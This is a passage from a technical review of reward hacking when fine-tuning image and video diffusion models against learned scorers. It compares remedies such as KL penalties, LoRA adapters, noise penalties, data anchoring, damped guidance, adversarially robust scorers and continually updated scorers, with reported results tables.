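$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big) \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(x_{t+\Delta t}\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t+\Delta t}\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

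Each step of a noisy sampler draws from a Gaussian. The two networks' Gaussians have the same spread, so the divergence at one step depends only on the distance between their centres. For flow models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, reduce it to a difference between velocities. With $t$ running from noise to picture and $\sigma_t$ as the sampler's noise level, it is

$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t\, t}{2(1-t)}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2}\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

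The developer therefore has to keep a copy of the reference model and run it on the noisy images that the tuned generator produces. The sum is only an upper bound, so it also penalizes changes to intermediate steps that don't affect the finished picture.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) instead starts from the finished image, adds noise to it, and compares how well the tuned network and the reference model predict the velocity. If the tuned network's error is smaller, the image has probably become more likely. The unknown constant $Z$ in the tilted distribution is the same for every image of a prompt, so subtracting the prompt's average cancels it.

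### Runs with and without the penalty

Fan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against ImageReward on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, some rabbits had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, the images scored high on both ImageReward and an aesthetic score not used in training. The test used only one prompt and 50 images from each model.

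Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for three targets and measured quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. Before tuning, the model's target scores were 0.63 for GenEval, 0.59 for legible text and 21.72 for PickScore.

| Target | KL penalty | Target score | LAION aesthetic | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
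| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Legible text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Legible text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty barely lowered the target score and prevented most of the damage, although training took longer. Without the penalty, the PickScore runs produced nearly identical pictures in one style from different starting noises. The PickScore rows don't show this because scores for single images can't measure variety. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues occasionally saw reward hacking on some prompts.

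A KL penalty also keeps images matched to the prompt when the score doesn't depend on the prompt. *PRDP* (2024) fine-tuned a generator to score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. It reports that DDPO without a penalty came to produce similar images for every prompt, while its own penalized method still produced the right animals. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

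### Early stopping is a different constraint

Early stopping limits how many updates the generator receives but doesn't change the direction of each update. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty does more than stop training early. Their GenEval run without the penalty had lost a lot of image quality by the time it scored 0.95, and stopping sooner would have produced fewer correct objects. In language models, Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. Liang and colleagues found that, at similar scores, image generators showed similar hacking with and without the penalty.

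These results can all be right because the targets differ. A detailed kitchen with a handbag left of a toaster passes GenEval just as well as the same two objects on a blank background. A generator can therefore reach 0.95 in many ways, and the penalty can favour those closest to the reference model. If only exploits reach the score, as with the artifacts in the meadow example, there are no better alternatives to favour. A KL penalty is therefore probably more useful with scorers that check a definite fact than with preference scorers, whose scores can keep rising after the images stop improving.

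### Choosing the weight, and what it costs

Liu and colleagues adjust the penalty's weight so that the divergence stays small and nearly constant during training. A weight that works for one generator may fail for another. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that, when tuned with DRaFT, SDXL made good images at a weight of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 hours on an H100 GPU, so searching for a good weight is slow. Changing the scorer also changes the right weight, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters and each scorer has its own arbitrary scale.

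The penalty can also hold back useful changes. *iADD* (2026) compared methods' diversity at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity. Adding a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the penalized version did worse than the paper's own method without the penalty.

Some of the improvement lost to a KL penalty would have corrected mistakes in the reference model. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to produce pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Fan and colleagues tuned it to draw the flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. A KL penalty discourages this correction as much as it would an exploit that is equally unlikely under the reference model, so with a very strong penalty the model would have kept producing whiskey-related pictures.

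*Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) shows the same weakness in a toy problem. DPOK started from a poor pretrained model and ended up even further from the true data, while the paper's own method moved closer to that data at the same average reward.

### Small adapters

An adapter limits how training can change the generator. The usual kind, LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 32, this leaves about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. After training, a studio can weaken the correction by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1.

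LoRA is weak protection on its own, because low rank restricts how complicated a change can be, and making every picture more colourful is a simple change. Fan and colleagues used LoRA, and the rabbits from the model they trained without the penalty still came out over-saturated. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also broke down with LoRA in the DRaFT experiments.

### Penalizing only the suspicious images

*GARDO* tries to reduce the cost of the KL penalty by applying it selectively. In the tilted distribution, the relative probability of two images is

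$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\; e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}.$$

If the scorer ranks two images as people would, the developer wants the generator to shift probability to the higher-scoring one, and a penalty only slows that shift. The shift does harm when the scorer ranks them in the wrong order. *GARDO* therefore penalizes images that the training scorer ranks differently within a batch than other scorers do.

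The method depends on at least some of the other scorers detecting the exploit. When Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2, the scores from three held-out scorers all rose while the images became over-saturated, so a selective penalty based on those three might not have prevented the over-saturation. Scorers used to select images for the penalty also influence training, so the studio needs different ones for its final check.

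### Unlikely starting noise

A search over the starting noise leaves the generator's weights unchanged but can give it noise unlike any used in its training. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced DNO, a gradient method that adjusts both the starting noise and the noise added at each of 50 steps. They used the prompt "black duck" with a reward for brightness, and after 50 updates the duck was white.

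Their remedy is a penalty on noise that a Gaussian would almost never produce. The density of the noise is a poor guide to this. An all-zero vector has the highest density of all, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random numbers, and a random draw of that size nearly always has a length close to 128. Tang and colleagues instead cut the noise vector $z$ into $m$ pieces of $k$ numbers each, usually pairs. The pieces of an ordinary draw have an average close to zero and a covariance close to the identity matrix. If $M_1$ is the length of the average piece, the probability of a value that large is at most

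$$p_1 = 2\,e^{-mM_1^2/(2k)},$$

capped at 1. A similar bound $p_2$ covers the covariance. The search then maximizes

$$r(G(z,c),c) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[\log p_1(\Pi z)+\log p_2(\Pi z)\big],$$

where $G$ is the frozen generator, $\Pi$ shuffles the numbers at random and $\gamma$ sets the strength. At the same brightness, the penalized pictures matched the prompt better. The effect was smaller with learned scorers. When the target was the aesthetic score, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and hardly slowed the search.

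Because random shuffling averages the penalty over all orders of the numbers in the noise, the penalty depends only on which numbers occur, not on where they are. Sorting an ordinary draw into a smooth ramp from low to high values would leave the penalty unchanged, although the generator has practically never been given such noise. A penalty on the noise's power spectrum would detect the ramp.

*MIRA* argues against noise penalties in general, because a small change in noise can produce a very different picture. It instead penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. On CMMD, a standard measure, the distance from 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.063 for *MIRA* and 0.281 for DNO. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred *MIRA*'s images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. On the larger SDXL, the figure was only 55.75%.

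*MIRA*'s images also had lower aesthetic scores than DNO's, so part of the preference may reflect less optimization. When the target was the aesthetic score, GPT-4o preferred *MIRA*'s images to those from best-of-50 selection with the same running time for 53.3% of 45 prompts. That result is compatible with no difference, so a studio using a learned aesthetic scorer may get much the same benefit by making 50 pictures and keeping the one that scores highest.

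### Real images as an anchor

The usual KL penalty compares the generator with its earlier self. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method called DDRL that anchors it to a dataset instead, by penalizing

$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log \pi(x)] + \text{constant}.$$

In practice, this means continuing some of the ordinary pre-training on the dataset during tuning, as ReFL also does. The survey reports that DDRL's developers tested it with over a million GPU hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations. The survey calls this kind of regularization critical for preventing reward hacking in large-scale training.

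Reversing the order of the two distributions changes what the penalty prevents. Suppose the studio's generator raises its share of neon artifacts from 0.1% to 50% and reduces everything else in proportion. The usual penalty is 2.76 nats. If the dataset contains no artifacts but otherwise matches the untuned output, the data anchor's penalty is only 0.69 nats. If the generator instead stops making vivid meadows, which were 10% of its output, the usual penalty is only 0.105 nats, while the data anchor's is infinite. The data anchor protects variety very strongly, but it is weaker than the usual penalty against a new kind of image.

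The best possible distribution under a data anchor shows this more sharply. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives, for every image that occurs in the data,

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{\mu - r(x)},$$

where $\mu$ is at least as large as the highest available score and makes the probabilities add up to one. Any probability left over goes to the highest-scoring images outside the data. Take photographs that are 90% ordinary meadows (score 0) and 10% vivid ones (score 1), with artifacts still scoring 5. At $\alpha=1$, the photographed kinds get $0.9/5 + 0.1/4 = 20.5\%$ of the output and the artifacts get the other 79.5%. Only above $\alpha\approx4.9$ do the artifacts disappear, and by then the share of vivid meadows has risen only to about 12%.

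That calculation assumes unlimited training and a network that can represent any probability distribution. In practice, training on photographs also changes the weights used to generate similar pictures, which may be why DDRL works better than the formula suggests. However, in earlier work on supervised tuning, Fan and colleagues found that an anchor comparing the tuned and untuned networks' predictions preserved visual quality better than one based on the untuned generator's own images.

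### Manifold drift

Han and colleagues study tuning on fixed pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. They treat the reference model's output as a smooth surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. A small update to the weights moves the image made from a given starting noise. This movement can have one part along the surface and another at right angles to it, called the normal component. They prove that if the normal component is not zero, every sufficiently small step in the direction of the movement takes the image off the surface, because the distance from the surface grows in proportion to the step, while the surface bends only in proportion to the square of the step.

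This is a sufficient condition for leaving the surface. It doesn't show that every update causes drift, how far the image moves, or whether people would notice. The theorem also applies to any loss function, so it doesn't establish a problem specific to preference tuning. The surface is an idealization, since the reference model gives practically any image some tiny probability. Han and colleagues accept that leaving the surface can help when the reference model is weak.

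They object specifically to FlowDPO, which compares velocity errors. Let $\ell = \|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x-\epsilon)\|^2$ be the tuned network's error on an image, and $\Delta$ that error minus the reference model's. FlowDPO lowers $\Delta^w-\Delta^l$, where $w$ marks the preferred image and $l$ the rejected one. It can do this by making the error on the rejected image ever larger, even if the error on the preferred image also grows, and nothing determines what the generator learns to produce instead.

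Their method, ThermoDPO, adds an anchor to the preferred image. With $t$ running from noise to picture, the version used in the experiments minimizes

$$\tau\,\log\!\Big(1 + e^{(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)/\tau} + e^{\,t^2\ell^w/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = \frac{1-t}{\beta}.$$

The last term alone keeps the loss at or above $t^2\ell^w$, so however badly the network does on the rejected image, it can't reach a low loss without predicting the preferred image well. The factor $t^2$ makes this constraint strongest near the finished picture.

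Han and colleagues first tested this on a curved surface in three dimensions with two preferred bumps. They counted a point as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value. "Training on winners" means ordinary flow matching on only the preferred points.

| Method, $\beta=1$ where it applies | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
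| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| Training on winners | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| FlowDPO and training on winners | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

The KL penalty kept points on the surface but prevented much of the improvement. Simply training on the winners did nearly as well as ThermoDPO.

The image experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for legible text. The table gives results at a guidance scale of 4.5, a sampler setting that controls how strongly the prompt affects the image.

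| Method | Legible text | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| Training on winners | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO and training on winners | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

ThermoDPO had the highest average gain over the four columns, 16.0% against 13.8% for each of the two other FlowDPO variants. But at a guidance scale of 2.0, FlowDPO combined with training on winners beat ThermoDPO on legible text, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, and trailed it by only 0.01 on GenEval. At both settings, training on winners alone scored best on all three held-out measures but had the smallest text gain of the constrained methods. A studio that mainly wants to avoid damage could reasonably start with training on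 winners alone, and move to a pairwise method if the improvement is too small.

### When guidance misses the distribution it aims for

Guidance, which steers an image as it forms, can in theory sample exactly from the tilted distribution. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that the usual implementation doesn't, even when the images and the score are as simple as possible.

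Write $\lambda=1/\beta$ for the strength of the tilt. From a half-noisy image $x_t$, exact guidance follows the gradient of

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X)}\mid x_t\big],$$

an average over every finished image $X$ that $x_t$ could still become. Practical methods replace the average with one or a few predicted images. With a single prediction, the logarithm and exponential cancel and the sampler just climbs the score of that image, as if the outcome were already settled.

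Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the effect when the images follow a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the score is minus the squared distance from a target. Their formulas give these values:

| $\lambda\sigma^2$ | Mean's movement towards target, exact | With one prediction | Variance left, exact | With one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
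| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

At $\lambda\sigma^2=1$, the average image overshoots the target and most of the variety is lost. Adding predictions helps slowly, because with $k$ predictions the resulting distribution can move away from the one-prediction result at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k}$.

Their remedy, damping, weakens the guidance while the outcome is still uncertain:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda s_t^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{s_t^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\Big(\frac{t}{1-t}\Big)^2,$$

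where $s_t^2$ is the variance that the finished image still has once $x_t$ is known.

With $\lambda\sigma^2=1$, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength at the end. This damping is exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. For real images, $\sigma$ is a setting tuned by eye. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev with a score for blueness. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the background blue and left the fox orange. With ImageReward as the score, damping kept details of the prompt that ordinary guidance dropped. These are example images, so they show that damping can work but not how often.

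Guidance has a second weakness when good images form a separate group. If the score is flat within each group, its gradient gives no direction, so a guided sampler ends in the better of two equally common groups only half the time. Keeping the best of $n$ samples raises this to $1-2^{-n}$, or 94% for $n=4$. That can also overshoot the exact tilt, which would choose the better group only 73% of the time if that group scores one point higher and $\lambda=1$.

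Damping brings the sampler closer to the tilted distribution but doesn't correct the scorer. In the meadow example, 11% of the pictures are still neon artifacts under an exact tilt at $\beta=1$.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a very small KL distance may not prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that when a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can score much higher at a small KL distance without any gain in quality. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

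A short construction shows why. Let the tuned generator copy the reference model most of the time, but with probability $q$ draw only from the reference model's images that score above some level $s$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le q\,\ln\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(r>s)}, \qquad \text{gain in mean score} \ge q\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big).$$

Suppose the share of images scoring above $s$ falls as $1/s^2$ and the mean score is near zero. With $s$ equal to one million and $q=0.001$, the divergence is at most 0.028 nats and the mean score rises by about 1,000. Average quality hardly changes, because only one picture in a thousand is different. If the scores instead followed a Gaussian, no generator within 0.028 nats of the original could raise the mean by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

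Image scorers can't have errors like this in the strict sense, because their scores are bounded. CLIP similarity and VQAScore can't exceed 1. ImageReward has no built-in ceiling, but pixel values have a limited range, and a continuous network has a highest score over that range. A few rare pictures could still score far above the rest, which is what matters in practice. Ye and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ selection levelled off soon after 200 images, which suggests that the untuned generator produces no such pictures, at least down to a frequency of about one in several hundred.

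Much higher scores exist beyond that range. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the average aesthetic score was 5.37 without tuning, 6.53 after ten minutes of best-of-$n$ selection, and 8.59 after five minutes of searching the noise. Suppose the reference model made pictures scoring that high with probability $10^{-50}$. If 1% of the tuned model's output were such pictures, its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 1.1 nats, but the mean score would rise by just 0.03. Raising the mean by a full point would require nearly a third of the output to be such pictures, and the divergence would be about 35 nats. Because the scorer's scale is narrow, a few extreme pictures can raise the mean only slightly.

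No published study appears to have measured these tails for preference scorers. A studio could make several thousand images for one prompt and plot the logarithm of the share that score above each value. A straight or steepening line would suggest a light tail within the sampled range. If the line flattens, the studio should look at the highest-scoring images before relying on a KL penalty.

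## Making the scorer harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can exploit the scorer's mistakes but doesn't correct them. Correcting them lets the studio tune with a weaker penalty. In the meadow example, neon artifacts outnumber ordinary images once $\beta$ falls below about 0.74. If the studio lowered the artifacts' score from 5 to 2, which is still far too high, that threshold would fall to about 0.29. Developers have tried to correct scorers by training them on known exploits, making their scores less sensitive to small changes, updating them during tuning, and collecting more varied comparisons.

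### Retraining on the exploits

Nguyen and colleagues tried the most obvious fix in 2014. They took images that had fooled a classifier and added them to its training data as an extra class. They then trained a new network on the enlarged set and searched for images that fooled it.

Retraining the network with fooling images as an extra class failed for handwritten digits. The first round added 6,000 fooling images, and each later round added 1,000. After fifteen rounds the extra class made up a quarter of the training data, but evolution still found unrecognisable images that the newest network classified as digits.

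On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the usual size of a class, cut the median confidence that the pattern search reached from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on photographs stayed about the same. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

Part of the improvement came from detecting how the images were made. The new network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures, which come from the same kind of pattern-drawing network, in the fooling class. The reported test used only the pattern search, so static or gradient ascent might still have fooled the new network. A longer search might have too, since AlexNet's apparent resistance to static disappeared when the search ran longer.

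A preference scorer could take the same shortcut. If every neon meadow in the new training data comes from the tuned generator, the scorer may learn to recognise that generator's texture and still give strong colour high scores. The studio can make this less likely by adding human-labelled pairs that differ only in saturation, and vivid pictures that people like. Hong and colleagues avoided retraining a network, since their ArtifactReward adapts only the wording of a question.

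### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses a new exploit at every step. For each training image $x$, the developer searches for the small change $\delta$ that hurts the network most, then trains the network on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\rho$ is the largest change allowed. Kim and Sim consider this impractical for preference scorers because it needs a more expressive model and more labelled data.

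At least one version needs no labels. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* uses a method called FARE, which trains CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ to keep its original output even when the image is under attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2 .$$

This suits several scorers described earlier. With the prompt fixed, PickScore is linear in the image embedding, and so is the LAION aesthetic predictor. For a linear score with weights $w$,

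$$\big|w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)-w\cdot\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big| \le \|w\|\,\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\|,$$

so a small FARE loss directly limits how much a small change can move the score. A studio could therefore apply FARE to the encoder of a scorer it already has, using unlabelled pictures.

The published tests measure similarity between images rather than preference. One test used people's choices of which of two pictures looked more like a third. A standard CLIP model matched these choices 85.1% of the time, and the FARE version 91.1%. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255, the standard model matched 0.0% of the choices and the FARE version 71.8%. The improvement on ordinary images is unusual, since robust training normally reduces accuracy somewhat. On a second dataset, made of small image patches, the FARE version reached only 20.3%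 under attack, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Robust scorers also give more useful gradients. *CLIPAG* (2023) reports that adversarial training of CLIP's image encoder makes it possible to produce recognisable pictures by optimizing pixels directly. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, found that these pictures still depended heavily on averaging over random views. Their model, CLIP-JEM, combines adversarial training with a modern form of the 2014 experiment. At each training step, the current network makes fooling images for the captions in the batch by gradient ascent from noise, then learns to score them below the real photographs. This keeps the negative examples up to date as the network changes.

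FID measures how far a set of images is from a set of photographs, and lower is better. With the same architecture and training set-up, pictures from adversarial training alone scored 82.0, or 47.6 with random views, while those from CLIP-JEM scored 26.7 without random views. The search took only 50 steps, so a longer one might still find exploits.

Ganz and Elad also attacked both models as scorers, using edited pictures that matched a text, the unedited originals and pure noise. The attack changed pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 to lower the scores of the matching edits and raise those of the originals and the noise.

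| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good edit | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited original | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

CLIP scored attacked noise about as high as an untouched good edit. With CLIP-JEM, the attack hardly changed any score, and the ranking stayed correct. Even without an attack, CLIP scored good pictures higher with some random noise mixed in than without it, while CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. If PickScore and HPSv2 inherited this bias toward noise from CLIP, it could help explain the grain in images tuned with ReFL and DRaFT.

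### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing leaves the network as it is and averages its output over many noisy copies of the input. For a scorer, this means replacing $r(x)$ with

$$r_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[r(x+\delta)\big].$$

The random views in Liu and colleagues' *FuseDream* work similarly, because an adversarial pattern has to fool the scorer on most of the altered copies at once.

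Smoothing with Gaussian noise also guarantees that, if the original score lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed score can't change faster than $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ per unit of distance between images. This guarantee can be too weak to help, because a barely visible change can cover a large distance. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 moves the image a distance of about 6.1. For $\sigma=0.2$, the guarantee then limits the change in score to about 12, which rules nothing out because the score can't change by more than 1. Smoothing may still work well in practice, but the studio has to test it rather than rely on the theorem.

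### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim take the idea of a worst case from adversarial training and leave the scorer's weights alone, as smoothing does. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), gives each image the lowest score found in a small neighbourhood around it. Finding the true minimum would take a search for every image, so they take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

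$$\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\| .$$

The last form, a first-order approximation, shows that the generator gets less reward for an image where the score changes steeply, because a small change to the image would be enough to lower the score a lot.

They apply the same idea to the generator's weights $\theta$. Before each update, they temporarily shift the weights by a distance $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They generate an image with the shifted weights, shift that image as well, and compute the gradient there. They then apply the update to the original weights. This favours weights that keep their score when changed slightly.

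The motivation is the link described earlier between a steeper score and lower PickScore and ImageReward values. Kim and Sim call this a correlation with human preference, but PickScore and ImageReward are also scorers rather than direct human ratings.

They then added RSA-FT to four methods that pass the gradient of HPSv2 into the generator: DRaFT, ReFL, and the related methods AlignProp and DRTune. The table shows how much adding RSA-FT changes each score on the HPSv2 test prompts. These changes are calculated from the reported scores because some of the printed differences don't match them.

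| Generator | Method | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRaFT | +1.41 | +0.24 | +0.065 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | +7.09 | +1.32 | +0.496 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | +0.86 | +0.17 | +0.109 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRTune | +0.64 | +0.01 | +0.061 |
| SDXL | ReFL | +1.45 | +0.42 | +0.072 |
| SDXL | DRTune | +1.38 | +0.16 | +0.113 |
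| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL | +0.21 | +0.04 | +0.017 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DRTune | +0.55 | +0.08 | +0.050 |

The paper's table lists an ImageReward of 1.452 for DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the text gives 0.903. The figure above is based on 0.903, which is more plausible.

RSA-FT raised every score, including the target score, so it doesn't work by holding the generator back. It seems to improve the optimization itself, much as averaging over altered copies did with BLIP-2. Most of the gains are small. The one large gain is for AlignProp, which on its own had lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL with RSA-FT ended at a PickScore of 22.41, compared with 22.40 before any tuning. In the ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, shifting only the image or only the weights helped the other three methods but slightly lowered PickScore with DRTune.

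Seventeen people also compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Across the four combinations of generator and method, they preferred the RSA-FT images in 57% to 65% of comparisons for looks and in 57% to 68% for fit to the prompt. Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence, because the study was small.

The neighbourhood is tiny. The best of the three distances tested was 0.01. If this is an ordinary distance over all the pixel values, as the formula suggests, spreading it evenly over a 512 × 512 picture changes each value by about 0.00001, far less than one of the 255 steps in a normal image file. Making a meadow visibly more colourful requires a distance thousands of times larger.

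RSA-FT can discourage narrow peaks in the score, but even a wider neighbourhood wouldn't necessarily help with colour either. If the score rises steadily with saturation, its slope is the same at every saturation level. RSA-FT then subtracts the same amount from every picture, so the generator gains as much as before by adding colour.

### A scorer that keeps learning

The studio can also update the scorer while it tunes the generator, so that the scorer sees exploits as they appear. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, do this with reference images. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO against PickScore, and had a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, make eight reference images for each prompt. Whenever the tuned generator's average score rose above the references' average, they took it as a sign of reward hacking and trained the last two layers of PickScore's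 image encoder to tell the two groups apart:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{ref}}[\log R(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{gen}}[\log(1-R(x))].$$

If the scorer could learn this perfectly, it would give each image the score

$$R^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is now the distribution of the reference images. Suppose half of the reference meadows are ordinary and half are vivid, while the tuned generator makes 68.1% ordinary, 20.6% vivid and 11.2% neon images, as in the example at $\beta=1$. Vivid images would score 0.71, ordinary ones 0.42 and neon ones 0. Once the generator matched the references, every image would score 0.5 and the scorer would have nothing more to teach. A fully retrained scorer therefore rewards resemblance to the references, including any faults they have. In practice, PickScore keeps many of its old preferences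 because only two layers change.

The generator tuned with the new method reached a PickScore of 22.78, compared with 22.82 for ordinary Flow-GRPO and 21.70 before tuning. Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the new method's image quality to ordinary Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. Because the two methods' PickScores are almost equal, this is good evidence that the new method removed some exploits. Some of PickScore's bias survived, however, since the evaluators preferred the new method's aesthetics to the untuned generator's 72.6% of the time but still rated its image quality lower.

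Mao and colleagues also report that a KL penalty did worse, with a PickScore of 21.84. This is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, because their penalty was probably too strong. In the Flow-GRPO paper's experiments, a run with a KL penalty gained almost as much PickScore as one without.

Their second version drops PickScore and instead trains a small classifier to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier uses features from DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, which stays frozen. It scores both the whole picture and random patches, so it can respond to composition and texture. The evaluators preferred the results to the untuned generator's on aesthetics (72.4%), quality and fit to the prompt. The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69, although the generator was not trained on it directly.

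Some of this may come from copying a stronger generator, but the method did more than copy. In another comparison, the evaluators preferred it to ordinary supervised training on the references more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality. The choice of references matters a lot, since the output turned into anime when Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references.

### Why updating the scorer is not enough

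Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, studied a video generator with a scorer that judges half-noisy, compressed video without decoding it. When they kept the scorer fixed, its average score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, but the share of test videos with clear movement fell from 68.06% to 27.78%, so most of the videos had become nearly still. This improved other measures, such as subject consistency, which rose from 96.35 to 97.59 because an object that doesn't move looks the same in every frame.

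Updating the scorer continually did not prevent this by itself. The table compares the runs.

| Training | Step | Videos with clear motion (%) | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| Fixed scorer | 1,000 | 27.78 | 64.23 |
| Updated scorer, absolute target | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 |
| Updated scorer, absolute target | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 |
| CORE | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 |

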